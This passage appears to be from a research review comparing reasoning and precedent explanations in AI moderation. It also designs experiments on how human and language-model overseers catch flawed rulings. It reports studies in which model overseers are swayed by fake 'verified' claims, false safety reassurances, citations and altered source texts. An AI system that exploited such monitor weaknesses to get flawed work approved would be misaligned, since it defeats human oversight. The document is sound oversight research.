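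### Sources and reliance

Experiments with sources come closer to measuring what overseers do. Unlike a precedent, a source can contain the answer itself. An overseer can look up Einstein's birthplace in an encyclopedia, but must still judge whether the landlord post is harassment after reading an earlier ruling.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues summarise an experiment by Kim and colleagues, from the CHI 2025 conference, on how people use a language model's answers. Explanations tended to make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Verifiable sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers and supported reliance on correct ones. On the earlier scores, explanations would mostly have raised people's criterion, while sources would have raised their sensitivity.

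This result supports linking each precedent to the original case, so that the moderator can catch any the system has invented or misdescribed. It is much weaker evidence on whether she would notice that a genuine precedent doesn't apply, because opening the link wouldn't be enough to establish that.

An experiment by Martin-Boyle and colleagues shows that doubts about an AI don't always change what people do. They built PaperTrail, an interface that breaks a language model's answers and the scientific papers behind them into separate claims. It shows which of an answer's claims the papers support, which they don't, and which relevant claims the answer left out. The comparison interface let people click on a sentence to see the source passage, as many commercial systems do.

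The study's 26 participants worked in research roles at NASA. Each did two tasks, one with each interface. In each task, they improved a draft of about 300 words that a language model had written about papers on Mars exploration. The researchers measured reliance by how closely the final text resembled the draft. A score of 1 meant that the participant had changed nothing of substance.

| | Source passages | PaperTrail |
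|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell significantly with PaperTrail, but reliance didn't. More than half of the participants mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes per task, and several complained that the system was slow. One wrote that the time pressure made them depend on the AI more and check it less. Unchecked reliance may have been higher than the results show, because the researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study, some of them for rushing through the tasks without using the interface.

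The moderator is also short of time, but she can act on a doubt much more easily, since rejecting a ruling takes one click and rewriting a technical draft takes considerable effort. The measure of reliance is also crude, because a participant who checked every claim and found the draft sound would have scored the same as one who never read it. And because the researchers didn't compare sound drafts with flawed ones, the study can't show whether the lower trust was better calibrated.

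It would be worth adapting PaperTrail's list of omitted claims for precedent explanations by listing similar cases that the system retrieved but did not cite. This would show directly when the system had cited cases selectively. Participants found PaperTrail cluttered, so a moderator with a long queue would need a much shorter version, such as "9 of the 15 closest posts stayed up".

### Quotations and surface similarity

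In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied which explanations people follow when deciding which of two competing AI systems to trust. They ran quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers, confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers 82%.

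The researchers measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team chose its answer. The best predictors of a right answer included how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). The best predictors of the team's choice included the presence of quotations (70%), similarity in meaning (66%) and overlap in wording (63%). Only one feature, whether the explanation grounded its answer in evidence, was among the top six for both. Teams abandoned a wrong answer 12% more often when explanations pointed to specific clues in the question.

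This is encouraging for explanations that quote the post and the rule, but it is weaker evidence for precedents. The players could check the evidence almost immediately because it was in the question they had just heard, whereas a cited case is outside the post and takes longer to read. The study was also observational, and the researchers note that systems may have given better explanations on easier questions. Explanations may not have mattered much anyway. One of the researchers, an experienced quiz player, reviewed recordings of the teams' discussions and judged that explanations were the reason for only 4.4% of revised answers, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the AI systems.

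Following that agreement worked very well for the quiz teams, and precedents can similarly give a moderator the impression that several decisions agree. But two precedents that one system chose to support its own ruling can't expose each other's mistakes the way two AI systems built by different people can. The teams were also vulnerable to false confirmation. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

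Surface similarity is a particular problem for precedents because of how systems find them. A search based on embeddings retrieves the earlier posts that most resemble the new one, so its results will look relevant whether or not the ruling is right. Showing matching phrases side by side would make the resemblance more striking. In the landlord case, the moderator would see two posts that each name a person and tell readers where to go, and she might not consider whether an office during opening hours is different from a home.

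## How language-model overseers respond to reasoning and precedent

A site with a long queue could replace the moderator with a second language model, which would act as the overseer and approve or reject each ruling. This model should catch the flaws that real moderators miss. In a simulated-user study, the model only stands in for a human overseer, so it should miss the same flaws that real moderators do.

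Suppose a site's human moderators reject 40% of flawed rulings and a model rejects 99%. The model is a much better overseer than the moderators, but that difference makes it a poor proxy for them. If reasoning steps make the model reject more rulings, the site still doesn't know how the steps would affect its moderators. Wang and Hu's replication of Rel-A.I. found large gaps between models and people even though its models were standing in for users. There is even less reason to expect a model working as an overseer to behave like a person.

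### Claims of careful checking

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on model overseers. Five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. In one task, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville and requires a low price, good food and good service. The overseer sees four candidates, seven excerpts from Yelp reviews and an assistant's recommendation. The recommendation is either correct (Le Sel) or breaks only one requirement (Chateau West, which is too expensive). One of the excerpts complains about an $80 meal.

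The prompt told each model that it was an independent quality-control reviewer, that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and that it should check claims against the evidence. The researchers then varied the account of the assistant's work that came with the recommendation:

- *None*: the recommendation alone.
- *Concise*: four steps, ending with the choice of the best match.
- *Detailed*: seven steps, which go through the requirements and state that the restaurant meets each one.
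- *Flawed verification*: the detailed version plus a claim to have re-examined one requirement and confirmed it. When the recommendation was wrong, this was the requirement it broke.

Chen and colleagues wrote these accounts, which they call *procedural traces*, from a template that always supported the recommendation. The accounts therefore resemble one-sided chain-of-thought explanations. They are not reasoning traces, because no model generated them on the way to an answer.

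The researchers also varied whether each review excerpt carried the name of the restaurant it described. Without the names, the overseer could read about the $80 meal but couldn't tell which restaurant had served it. Each model judged every combination three times, which produced 4,551 usable judgments. The table shows the results without names, for all five models together:

| Trace | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
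|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Flawed verification | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The model overseers rejected almost every wrong recommendation, however detailed the reasoning trace was, and 98% of those rejections named the requirement that the restaurant broke. Confident accounts of careful checking therefore did not make them approve bad work, which is a common worry. But more detailed traces did make them reject many more correct recommendations. Across both labelling conditions, each step up in detail multiplied the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by 1.44.

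Adding the restaurants' names to the excerpts multiplied those odds by 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.67). For an overseer that would otherwise reject 60% of correct recommendations, this means rejecting about 34%. The names lowered the false-alarm rate at every level of detail, but in three of the five models it still rose as the traces got longer:

| False-alarm rate, from no trace to flawed verification | Excerpts without names | Excerpts with names |
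|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | Little change |

Chen and colleagues describe the two Claude models as barely affected. This is less certain for excerpts without names, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 includes an effect larger than the one estimated for Gemma. The study also can't show why the Claude models were more robust, because they have the same developer and were the only two models in the study whose weights are not public.

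### Whether the traces changed sensitivity

Chen and colleagues conclude that the traces shifted the models' criterion (c) towards rejection but did not change their sensitivity (d′). The pooled d′ in the table is consistent with this, but the hit rates are too close to 100% to test it well. When an overseer catches every flaw, d′ depends partly on the small correction that keeps the formula from giving infinity. Without a trace, the five models together missed about four of 285 wrong recommendations, and with a detailed trace they missed none. Those four cases account for roughly 60% of the change in c.

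The results for single models are also less reassuring than the pooled ones. Qwen3-Next seems to have caught every wrong recommendation with or without a trace, but its false-alarm rate rose from 58% with no trace to 96% with the most elaborate one. Its d′, calculated from the published criterion values, fell from about 2.2 to 0.7. If half of all recommendations are wrong, a recommendation this model rejects has a 63% chance of being wrong when the model sees no trace and a 51% chance when it sees the most elaborate one.

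The trace may have made Qwen3-Next more likely to reject any recommendation, correct or not. The hit rate couldn't show this because it was already at its maximum. Alternatively, the trace may have made correct and incorrect recommendations harder for the model to tell apart. Harder tasks would distinguish the two explanations, because a pure shift in criterion would raise the hit rate along with the false-alarm rate.

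Two language models, one of which was also among the five overseers, sorted the overseers' stated reasons for all 934 false alarms, and human annotators largely agreed with them on a sample. When the excerpts had no names, about 60% of false alarms came with the complaint that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. Adding names eliminated that complaint, which had accounted for about 355 false alarms, but the total fell by only 250, from 592 to 342. Rejections for lack of a review that positively confirmed a requirement rose from about 65 to about 165. In some cases, then, adding names may only have replaced one objection with another.

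A model's stated reason may also differ from what drove its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that language models preferred answers labelled as coming from an expert to those attributed to an ordinary person, another model or an unknown source. The models' written reasons often did not mention the label.

It is also unclear which feature of the traces mattered. Chen and colleagues argue that it was the claims of checking rather than the length, because false alarms stopped rising after the detailed trace. But most of the extra text was added at that same point, when the trace grew from four steps to seven, and the last level added only one more step. A long trace with no claims of checking would be a better test.

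Chen and colleagues calculate that showing a model overseer the detailed trace is worthwhile for a site only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. This assumes that half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the experiment. If the system were right 80% of the time, it would make four correct rulings for each flawed one, instead of one, so the threshold would be about 60 times.

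The site could send a model's less confident rejections to a person, but this would work only with some models. When Gemma wrongly rejected a recommendation, its stated confidence averaged 76 out of 100, compared with 91 when it correctly accepted one. For Qwen3-Next, the averages were 94 and 95.

### Hidden flaws and the comparison with people

The experiment's main limit is that the evidence against each wrong recommendation was always on the screen. The results show that a false claim of checking didn't make these models ignore a visible problem, but they can't show whether such a claim would help hide a less obvious one. The flaw in the landlord ruling is less obvious because the post doesn't mention that tenants normally complain at the office.

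Other experiments suggest that models can be too trusting. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes one by Liu and Gao in which models looked for faults in code. The models found fewer faults when they were falsely told that an automated check had found the code safe, and instructions in the prompt didn't reliably fix this. In another, by Kapetanovic and colleagues, models moved their ratings towards earlier scores they had been told to ignore.

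*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) even includes a result in the opposite direction to Chen and colleagues' on much the same question. In one comparison, a small model, Qwen3-8B, judged answers with and without the reasoning behind them. It passed 64% of the answers without the reasoning and 94% with it. The published error rates imply the following:

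| Qwen3-8B as judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 43% | 24% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Answer with reasoning | 9% | 1% | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The reasoning made this model accept almost every answer. About 64% of the answers were wrong, so accepting more of them lowered the share the model judged correctly from 55% to 41%. Its d′ did not fall, although the value with reasoning is unreliable because it depends on very few rejected correct answers.

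Reasoning can make a model overseer's criterion for accepting answers stricter or looser. Perhaps an overseer with evidence tries to confirm each claim and rejects the answer when it can't, while an overseer without evidence treats the reasoning itself as a sign of quality. Testing this would require giving the same models the same reasoning with and without the evidence.

People have so far responded more like Qwen3-8B than like Chen and colleagues' models. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw full traces accepted more correct answers than those who saw none, but about the same number of wrong ones. This doesn't show that models are naturally more suspicious than people, because the experiments differed in other ways. Palod and colleagues' participants judged exam problems that most of them couldn't solve, and they had no independent evidence to consult. The traces they saw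 came from a real model's work and included expressions of doubt, while the restaurant traces contained only assurances. The restaurant prompt also included an instruction to verify claims. Chen and colleagues didn't test people on their tasks, so there is no direct comparison.

### Precedents given to a judge

Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *DA-RAC*, tested whether similar past cases improve a language model's judgments. Their judge reads an instruction and two responses and picks the better response. For each new pair, software retrieves the five most similar past pairs and adds them to the prompt, together with the response that people preferred in each. The researchers compared this with fixed sets of past pairs, with a step-by-step reasoning rubric and with no help. They ran each method three times on 50 pairs:

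| Share of judgments that matched people's | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar precedents (DA-RAC) | 91.3% | 84.7% |
| Fixed precedents, chosen to be typical | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| Fixed precedents, chosen to be varied | 64.7% | 80.7% |
| Fixed precedents, chosen at random | 52.0% | 76.0% |
| Reasoning rubric | 74.7% | 64.0% |
| No help | 70.0% | 72.7% |

The judge scored much higher with precedents than with the rubric, but the test has a serious flaw. The correct answer, coded as 0 or 1, was 0 for every pair, so a program that always answered 0 would score 100%, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The scores therefore measure only how often the judge answered 0.

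The precedents came from the same collection, so the preferred answer was presumably 0 in all of them too, and the judge may have partly copied that pattern. Copying alone can't explain the results, because GPT-4o mini scored only 52% with random precedents, but a model may copy more readily from examples that resemble the case it is judging. The researchers could check this by swapping the two responses in half of the pairs, so that the right answer was sometimes 1.

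DA-RAC also estimates how likely an ordinary judge is to agree with people on a new pair, based on whether it agreed with them on the most similar past pairs. This part of the study avoids the problem above because the outcomes vary, with the judge agreeing with people in 72% of cases. The estimates had a Brier score of 0.173, better than the score of about 0.202 from always stating 72%, so similar cases helped somewhat to predict where the judge would disagree with people. A site could use these estimates to decide which rulings a person should review.

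Even with better labels, DA-RAC wouldn't test precedent explanations. A system gives a precedent explanation to justify a ruling it has already made, whereas DA-RAC's software selects precedents by similarity before the judge decides. These precedents inform the judge's decision, much like the past cases in Chen and Zhang's Case Law Grounding.

### Deference to citations

There is better evidence on how models respond to the appearance of a citation. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave three models pairs of answers that differed only in that one displayed its sources. The models could choose either answer or call a tie, and a tie was the right response. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 86% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47%. The models almost never chose the answer without citations.

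The titles of the sources seem to have mattered more than their evidence. GPT-5.5 still favoured the cited version in 59% of pairs when that version showed only source titles. When the cited version showed the evidence text without titles, GPT-5.5 chose the plain version in 84% of pairs. Extra length without citations also counted against an answer.

However, citations did not outweigh a clear difference in quality. In another set of pairs, where both final answers were correct but the cited one left out a necessary step in its justification, all three models chose the uncited answer at least 99.5% of the time. When the cited answer was only slightly less specific, GPT-5.5 chose it about half the time. Citations therefore worked mostly as a tiebreaker, which matters for moderation because hard rulings are often close calls.

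Telling the models to ignore citations removed the bias but sometimes made them worse at picking the better-supported answer. Under the strictest instruction, which required a tie whenever both final answers were equally correct, GPT-5.5 picked the better-supported answer only 2% of the time. Under a milder instruction, GPT-5.5 picked it 99% of the time, but Claude fell to 72% and DeepSeek to 79%. Zhao and colleagues got better results by having the model rewrite both answers without their citations and then compare the rewritten versions. The three models then picked the better-supported answer at least 97% of the time, at five to six times the cost.

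These results are about choosing between two answers, so they give no hit or false-alarm rates for an overseer who approves or rejects one ruling. They also don't show whether people have the same bias. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models directly. Researchers had already judged 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, and four open models judged the same pairs.

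Hou and colleagues estimated how much each feature of an answer's citations changed its chance of winning, after allowing for length and content. An answer whose sources were one standard deviation more varied was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win with people and 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely with the models. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 points less likely to win with people and 12.8 points less likely with one model, Skywork, while two other models showed no clear effect. The models responded more strongly than people to the variety of sources, even though only the people could open them.

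Language models may trust a source too much even when they can read it. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, such as whether one repeals another. The researchers supplied the relevant legal texts, but in some cases altered a date, an exception or the relationship between two provisions so that the text pointed to a wrong answer. Although the prompt allowed the models to discount text that seemed misleading, they tended to trust the false legal text over their own prior knowledge, and this tendency was stronger in larger models.

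Of these experiments, Molfetta and colleagues' is the closest to the case of a misdescribed precedent. If the moderation system misdescribed the teacher post, a model overseer that saw only the description might accept it. An overseer that also had the original post could at least compare the two. But the models in the experiment were answering exam questions, and a model told to look for errors might be more careful.

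### Deciding when to check

An overseer that can look up the original post also has to decide when doing so is worth the time. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested such decisions with 324 invented scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner. At each of three stages, the model chooses an action, such as delegating a job, paying for a check, helping the partner or doing the job another way. The prompt gives all the costs and probabilities, so the researchers could calculate the best choice and the regret from any other.

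In one scenario, the partner has a 70% chance of being reliable in a given field. A reliable partner succeeds 90% of the time and an unreliable one 30%. The first and third jobs are in this field, and for each the model can delegate to the partner or pay for a backup that guarantees success. Between these two jobs, a software update has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's reliability, which leaves it equally likely to be reliable or unreliable.

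If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is reliable rises from 70% to 87.5% by Bayes' rule, and the possible reset lowers this to 72.5%. The chance of success on the third job is 0.725 × 0.9 + 0.275 × 0.3, or 73.5%. A failure would cost 12 units, so delegating has an expected cost of 3.18, which is less than the backup's fee of 3.50. If the partner fails at the first job, delegating the third has an expected cost of 5.88, so the backup is the better choice.

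In 74 scenarios, the model could pay for a check before work began. The check was worth its price in 42 of them and not in the other 32:

| | Best choice, all scenarios | Unnecessary checks (of 32) | Useful checks skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 26 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 13 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 29 | 2 |
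| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 21 | 8 |

The seven models bought 108 unnecessary checks and skipped only 21 useful ones. Of the unnecessary checks, 61 would have been useless even if they were free, because no result could have improved a later decision. An overseer would make the same mistake by looking up the restaurant case when it was going to reject the landlord ruling whatever it found.

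The models usually responded to evidence about their partner. Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories to test whether a model changed its choice when the evidence called for it and kept it otherwise. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in all 36 pairs but made the best choice in both histories in only 31 pairs. In one pair, the cheapest contract was best after the partner had succeeded, and a stricter one was best after it had failed. Sonnet and Gemini chose the stricter contract after the success and an even more protective one after the failure. They were right to be more cautious after the failure but were too cautious in both cases, like an overseer with reasonable sensitivity but too low a criterion.

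Chu and Huang tested whether better information about a partner's reliability leads to better decisions. In 24 scenarios, they gave the models the exact probability that the partner was reliable at each stage, which is the information perfectly calibrated trust would provide. Most decisions were already right without it. Among the decisions that changed, counting only those with the same history and a valid answer both with and without this information, 18 went from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. Each model played each scenario only once, and the benchmark doesn't vary explanations. A real overseer also rarely knows the exact costs and probabilities.

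## Designing a fair comparison of reasoning and precedent

No published experiment seems to have compared chain-of-thought and precedent explanations by showing overseers the same AI decisions with each. Results for the two styles come from different tasks, systems and participants, so a site can't use them to decide which style would work better for its moderators.

### The nearest comparisons

The closest experiment is the study of meals by Buçinca and colleagues. When the AI was wrong, the 65 participants who saw explanations in the real task judged 63% of meals correctly if the explanation showed similar meals and 48% if it listed ingredients. When the AI was right, they judged 78% and 81% correctly, and the difference was not significant. These averages give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.2 with similar meals, and a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 0.5 with ingredients. Seeing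 similar meals seems to have made people better at spotting errors and also readier to reject the AI's answers.

A list of ingredients is not a chain of reasoning, though. People can compare photographs at a glance, but they have to read an old moderation case. The AI's wrong recommendations also came with faulty explanations. In one example, it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. The study therefore can't show what people do when a wrong recommendation comes with well-chosen examples.

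*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared no explanation, explanations based on features of the case, explanations based on examples, and both types together. People who saw examples were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, but less likely to keep a right answer when the AI's was wrong. The examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI in general, the opposite of what happened with the meals.

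The content of the examples may matter. According to *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), examples supported appropriate reliance better than features did, partly because some of them were cases the AI had got wrong, which people took as a sign that it might be wrong again. A moderation system that cites only rulings the site has upheld would not give its overseers this warning.

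### Crossing style, correctness and soundness

A fair experiment would vary the explanation separately from the ruling. Researchers would prepare a set of correct and wrong rulings and write several explanations for each:

| | Sound | Flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps | Everything stated is true and relevant | One step claims that the landlord post gives a home address |
| Precedents | Apt: the cases are real and share the features the explanation names | Misapplied: a real case about a landlord's rude emails. Invented: a case the site never decided |

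The reasoning steps can be absent, sound or flawed, and the precedents can be absent, apt, misapplied or invented. Crossing them gives 12 versions of each ruling, including one with no explanation and six with both steps and precedents. Including both correct and wrong rulings doubles this to 24 conditions.

Here, an explanation is sound if everything in it is true and relevant, even if it leaves out something important. If it also had to be complete, no wrong ruling could have a sound explanation. The steps for the landlord ruling are sound, although they leave out where tenants normally complain. Cases like this may be the most important to test, since checking the steps won't reveal the error.

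Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used a smaller design of this kind. This is the experiment on sources that Martin-Boyle and colleagues summarise. Each of 308 participants answered eight factual questions with help from an AI that was right on four. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table adds d′ and c, calculated from the published rates:

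| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Sources mainly raised sensitivity, while explanations mainly made people readier to accept. People given both kept most of the gain in sensitivity but were also readier to accept. A study without the combined condition would not have shown this. The d′ values are low because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided.

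Crossing soundness with correctness has a side effect. If half of the explanations are flawed whether or not the ruling is right, spotting a flaw doesn't help an overseer judge the ruling. In practice, flaws may be more common when the ruling is wrong. Suppose overseers reject rulings at these rates:

| | Sound explanation | Flawed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ruling | 15% | 35% |
| Wrong ruling | 40% | 60% |

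In the experiment, the overseers would have a hit rate of 50%, a false-alarm rate of 25% and a d′ of 0.67. If the site's real system gave flawed explanations for 70% of its wrong rulings and 10% of its correct ones, the same overseers would have a hit rate of 54%, a false-alarm rate of 17% and a d′ of 1.05. Researchers should therefore measure how often the real system's explanations are flawed and weight the conditions by those rates before judging which style is better.

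Each participant should see only one type of explanation, because an explanation can keep affecting people after they stop seeing it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified buildings by architectural style with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations made them worse at the task even when they later did it alone.

### Length, tone, evidence and time

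Participants in every group should judge the same rulings. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on visual puzzles. The answers with written explanations came from one model, and the answers with heatmaps came from another. Each group saw six right answers and four wrong ones, but the groups may not have seen the same mistakes.

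The explanations should also be equally long, since Steyvers and colleagues found that extra text raises trust in both right and wrong answers. Another group could see a passage of the same length that only restates the post and the rule, which would show how much of any effect comes from having more to read. The combined explanation is harder to match in length, because it must either shorten both the reasoning and the precedent or be twice as long as the others. Testing both versions would show whether the choice affects the results.

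A fair comparison also has to control for tone. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations of varying persuasiveness raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Researchers could have one model write both the reasoning and the precedent explanations with the same expressions of certainty, then ask people who don't know the study's purpose to rate how confident and persuasive each text sounds.

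The underlying evidence is the hardest thing to equalise, because a precedent includes information about the site's past decisions that reasoning steps normally don't. If precedents did better, the reason might be this extra information and not the style of explanation. To separate the two, researchers could show every group the post, the rule and the same short summaries of past cases. The precedent explanation would then be based on those cases, and the reasoning steps on the rule. Both should refer to the same phrases in the post, since the quiz teams studied by Gor and colleagues corrected themselves more often when explanations pointed to specific clues.

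This would test the effect of style, but a site choosing between two products also needs to know what happens when each comes with its usual evidence, and that requires a separate comparison.

Researchers can give everyone the same time limit or let people take as long as they like. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, the evidence and explanations disappeared when time ran out and participants had to decide. Such a limit reproduces the time pressure of a busy queue, but it puts whichever explanation style takes longer to check at a disadvantage. Without a limit, one style might do better only because people spend longer on it. Ideally, researchers would randomly assign people to a short or a generous limit and compare the styles under each.

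Researchers should record reading time but not adjust the results for it. If precedents help by slowing people down, the adjustment would remove part of the effect. Reading times would also show whether people read the explanations at all. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports that many participants spent surprisingly little time on them.

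### Letting overseers open the cited case

If the moderator can't open the restaurant case, an experiment measures only how she responds to a description of it. A well-written invented precedent then looks exactly like a real one, so there is little point in testing the two separately. If she can open the case, the experiment also measures whether she does, how long she takes and whether she notices a mismatch. Moderators who try to open an invented precedent can then easily catch it, but the others can't.

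In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly in 37% of the cases where they opened a source and 24% of the cases where they didn't. Participants chose when to open a source, and more careful people may have opened more of them, so this difference doesn't show that opening a source improved their answers.

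Researchers should therefore randomly assign people to get no access to the precedents, a link to them, or the full cases on the screen. They shouldn't compare people who opened the precedents with people who read only the reasoning steps. The group with reasoning steps needs the same three levels of access to the same cases, or the precedent group will have more to check.

The explanation may change how much people check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people answers to medical questions and recorded whether they opened links or searched the web. Everyone read the same answers, but some people also saw how uncertain the model was about each reasoning step. This group checked outside sources less than people who saw no uncertainty information. Reasoning steps might similarly make a moderator feel that someone has already done the checking.

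### How many judgments it takes

Palod and colleagues found that people accepted 46.9% of wrong answers with two-sided explanations and 54.0% with reasoning traces. Neither is a precedent explanation, but a gap of this size is a reasonable target. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of judgments of wrong rulings per style is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

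With p₁ = 0.469 and p₂ = 0.540, this gives about 775.

The formula treats every judgment as independent, but some people accept rulings more readily than others. If each person judges m wrong rulings and any two of those judgments have a correlation of ρ, researchers must multiply the total number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four wrong rulings per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.3. Each style then needs about 1,000 judgments from 250 people, so comparing two styles takes 500 people. Under the same assumptions, the experiment by Palod and colleagues, with 25 people per condition, had only about a 14% chance of detecting the difference.

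If each person judged 20 wrong rulings, the study would need fewer people, about 112 per style, but more than twice as many judgments in total.

To compare sensitivity, each person should also judge four correct rulings. If people reject about half of the wrong rulings and 30% of the correct ones, 250 people per style would be enough to detect a difference in d′ of about 0.26. That is close to the difference between showing people similar meals and showing them ingredients in the study by Buçinca and colleagues.

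Other questions need more people. Testing whether flawed explanations do more harm in one style than in the other takes about four times as many judgments, if the difference in harm is also 7 points and each person sees only one kind of explanation. Running all 24 conditions at full size would be very expensive, so researchers should start with a few.

If everyone judged the same four wrong rulings, a difference in the results might come from something peculiar to those four. The study should therefore use dozens of rulings, and its analysis should allow for differences between rulings as well as between people. Kim and colleagues did this with their questions, and they used pilot data to work out how many participants they needed.

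### When errors are rare

Experiments usually make the AI wrong on a quarter to a half of cases, but a site wouldn't use a moderation system that bad. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 rulings are flawed, and an overseer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%:

| | Flawed rulings | Correct rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 16 | 196 |
| Accepted | 4 | 784 |

Overseer A catches 16 of the 20 errors but also rejects 196 correct rulings, so only about 8% of her rejections are justified. Overseer B has the same hit and false-alarm rates, but half of her rejections are justified because 20% of the rulings she sees are flawed.

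With so few errors, reviewing the rulings does more good than harm only if a missed error is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed error is only ten times as bad, the site would do better to approve everything unread. The overseer could still be useful at that ratio if she rejected rulings less readily. With the same d′ and the best criterion for that ratio, she would catch about nine errors and reject about 36 correct rulings.

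Real overseers may do worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), 25% of the AI's advice was wrong. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of all trials, with correct advice overridden in 20.8% and wrong advice in 9.7%. They therefore overrode 39% of the wrong advice (the hit rate) and 28% of the correct advice (the false-alarm rate). At the same rates, overseers would catch about eight of the 20 flawed rulings in the example and reject about 271 correct ones.

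People may also behave differently when errors are rare, but an experiment with a realistic error rate would have to be very large. If 2% of rulings are flawed, researchers would need 50,000 judgments per style to collect 1,000 judgments of flawed rulings, or 200 from each of 250 people. A more sensible design would compare the styles at a high error rate first, then test the better one at a lower rate.

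### From models to working moderators

Testing all 24 conditions on language models is cheap, so researchers can do this first to find confusing rulings and explanations that differ in tone. Before using a model as a proxy for people, they should check whether it reproduces the results of an earlier human experiment.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a test of this kind. In an earlier experiment on predicting incomes, people did best when shown similar examples, next best with no AI advice and worst when shown highlighted features. The test is whether models' performance follows the same order. On a second task, classifying biographies, the models were so accurate unaided that explanations could help little, and the paper therefore puts that task in an appendix.

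If a model used as a proxy gets the order wrong, or can already tell nearly all the right rulings from the wrong ones, researchers should stop using it and run the comparison directly with human participants.

The next stage is the experiment with about 250 lay people per style. It should include at least two kinds of task, because the same style can work well in one and badly in another. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, participants given written explanations corrected the AI's wrong answers 47.5% of the time on law school admission questions, compared with 27.5% when participants saw only the AI's answer. On visual puzzles, participants given written explanations did so only 16.2% of the time, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not significant.

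The study should stop here if d′ is close to zero with every style, because the cases are then too hard for lay people and the experiment reveals little about the explanations. It should also stop if the confidence interval for the difference in d′ includes only differences that the site decided beforehand were too small to matter. Stopping could rule out a style that helps only experts, so a few moderators should try the materials before anyone makes that decision.

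The last stage tests working moderators. Few sites have 500 moderators to divide into groups, so each moderator should use both styles in alternating weeks. The researchers would add rulings with known answers to the normal queue and ensure that decisions on them didn't affect real users. With 30 moderators, each would need to see about 26 flawed rulings per style to reach 775 per style in total. If 5% of the queue were flawed, each moderator would review about 520 rulings per style, which is only a few days' work.

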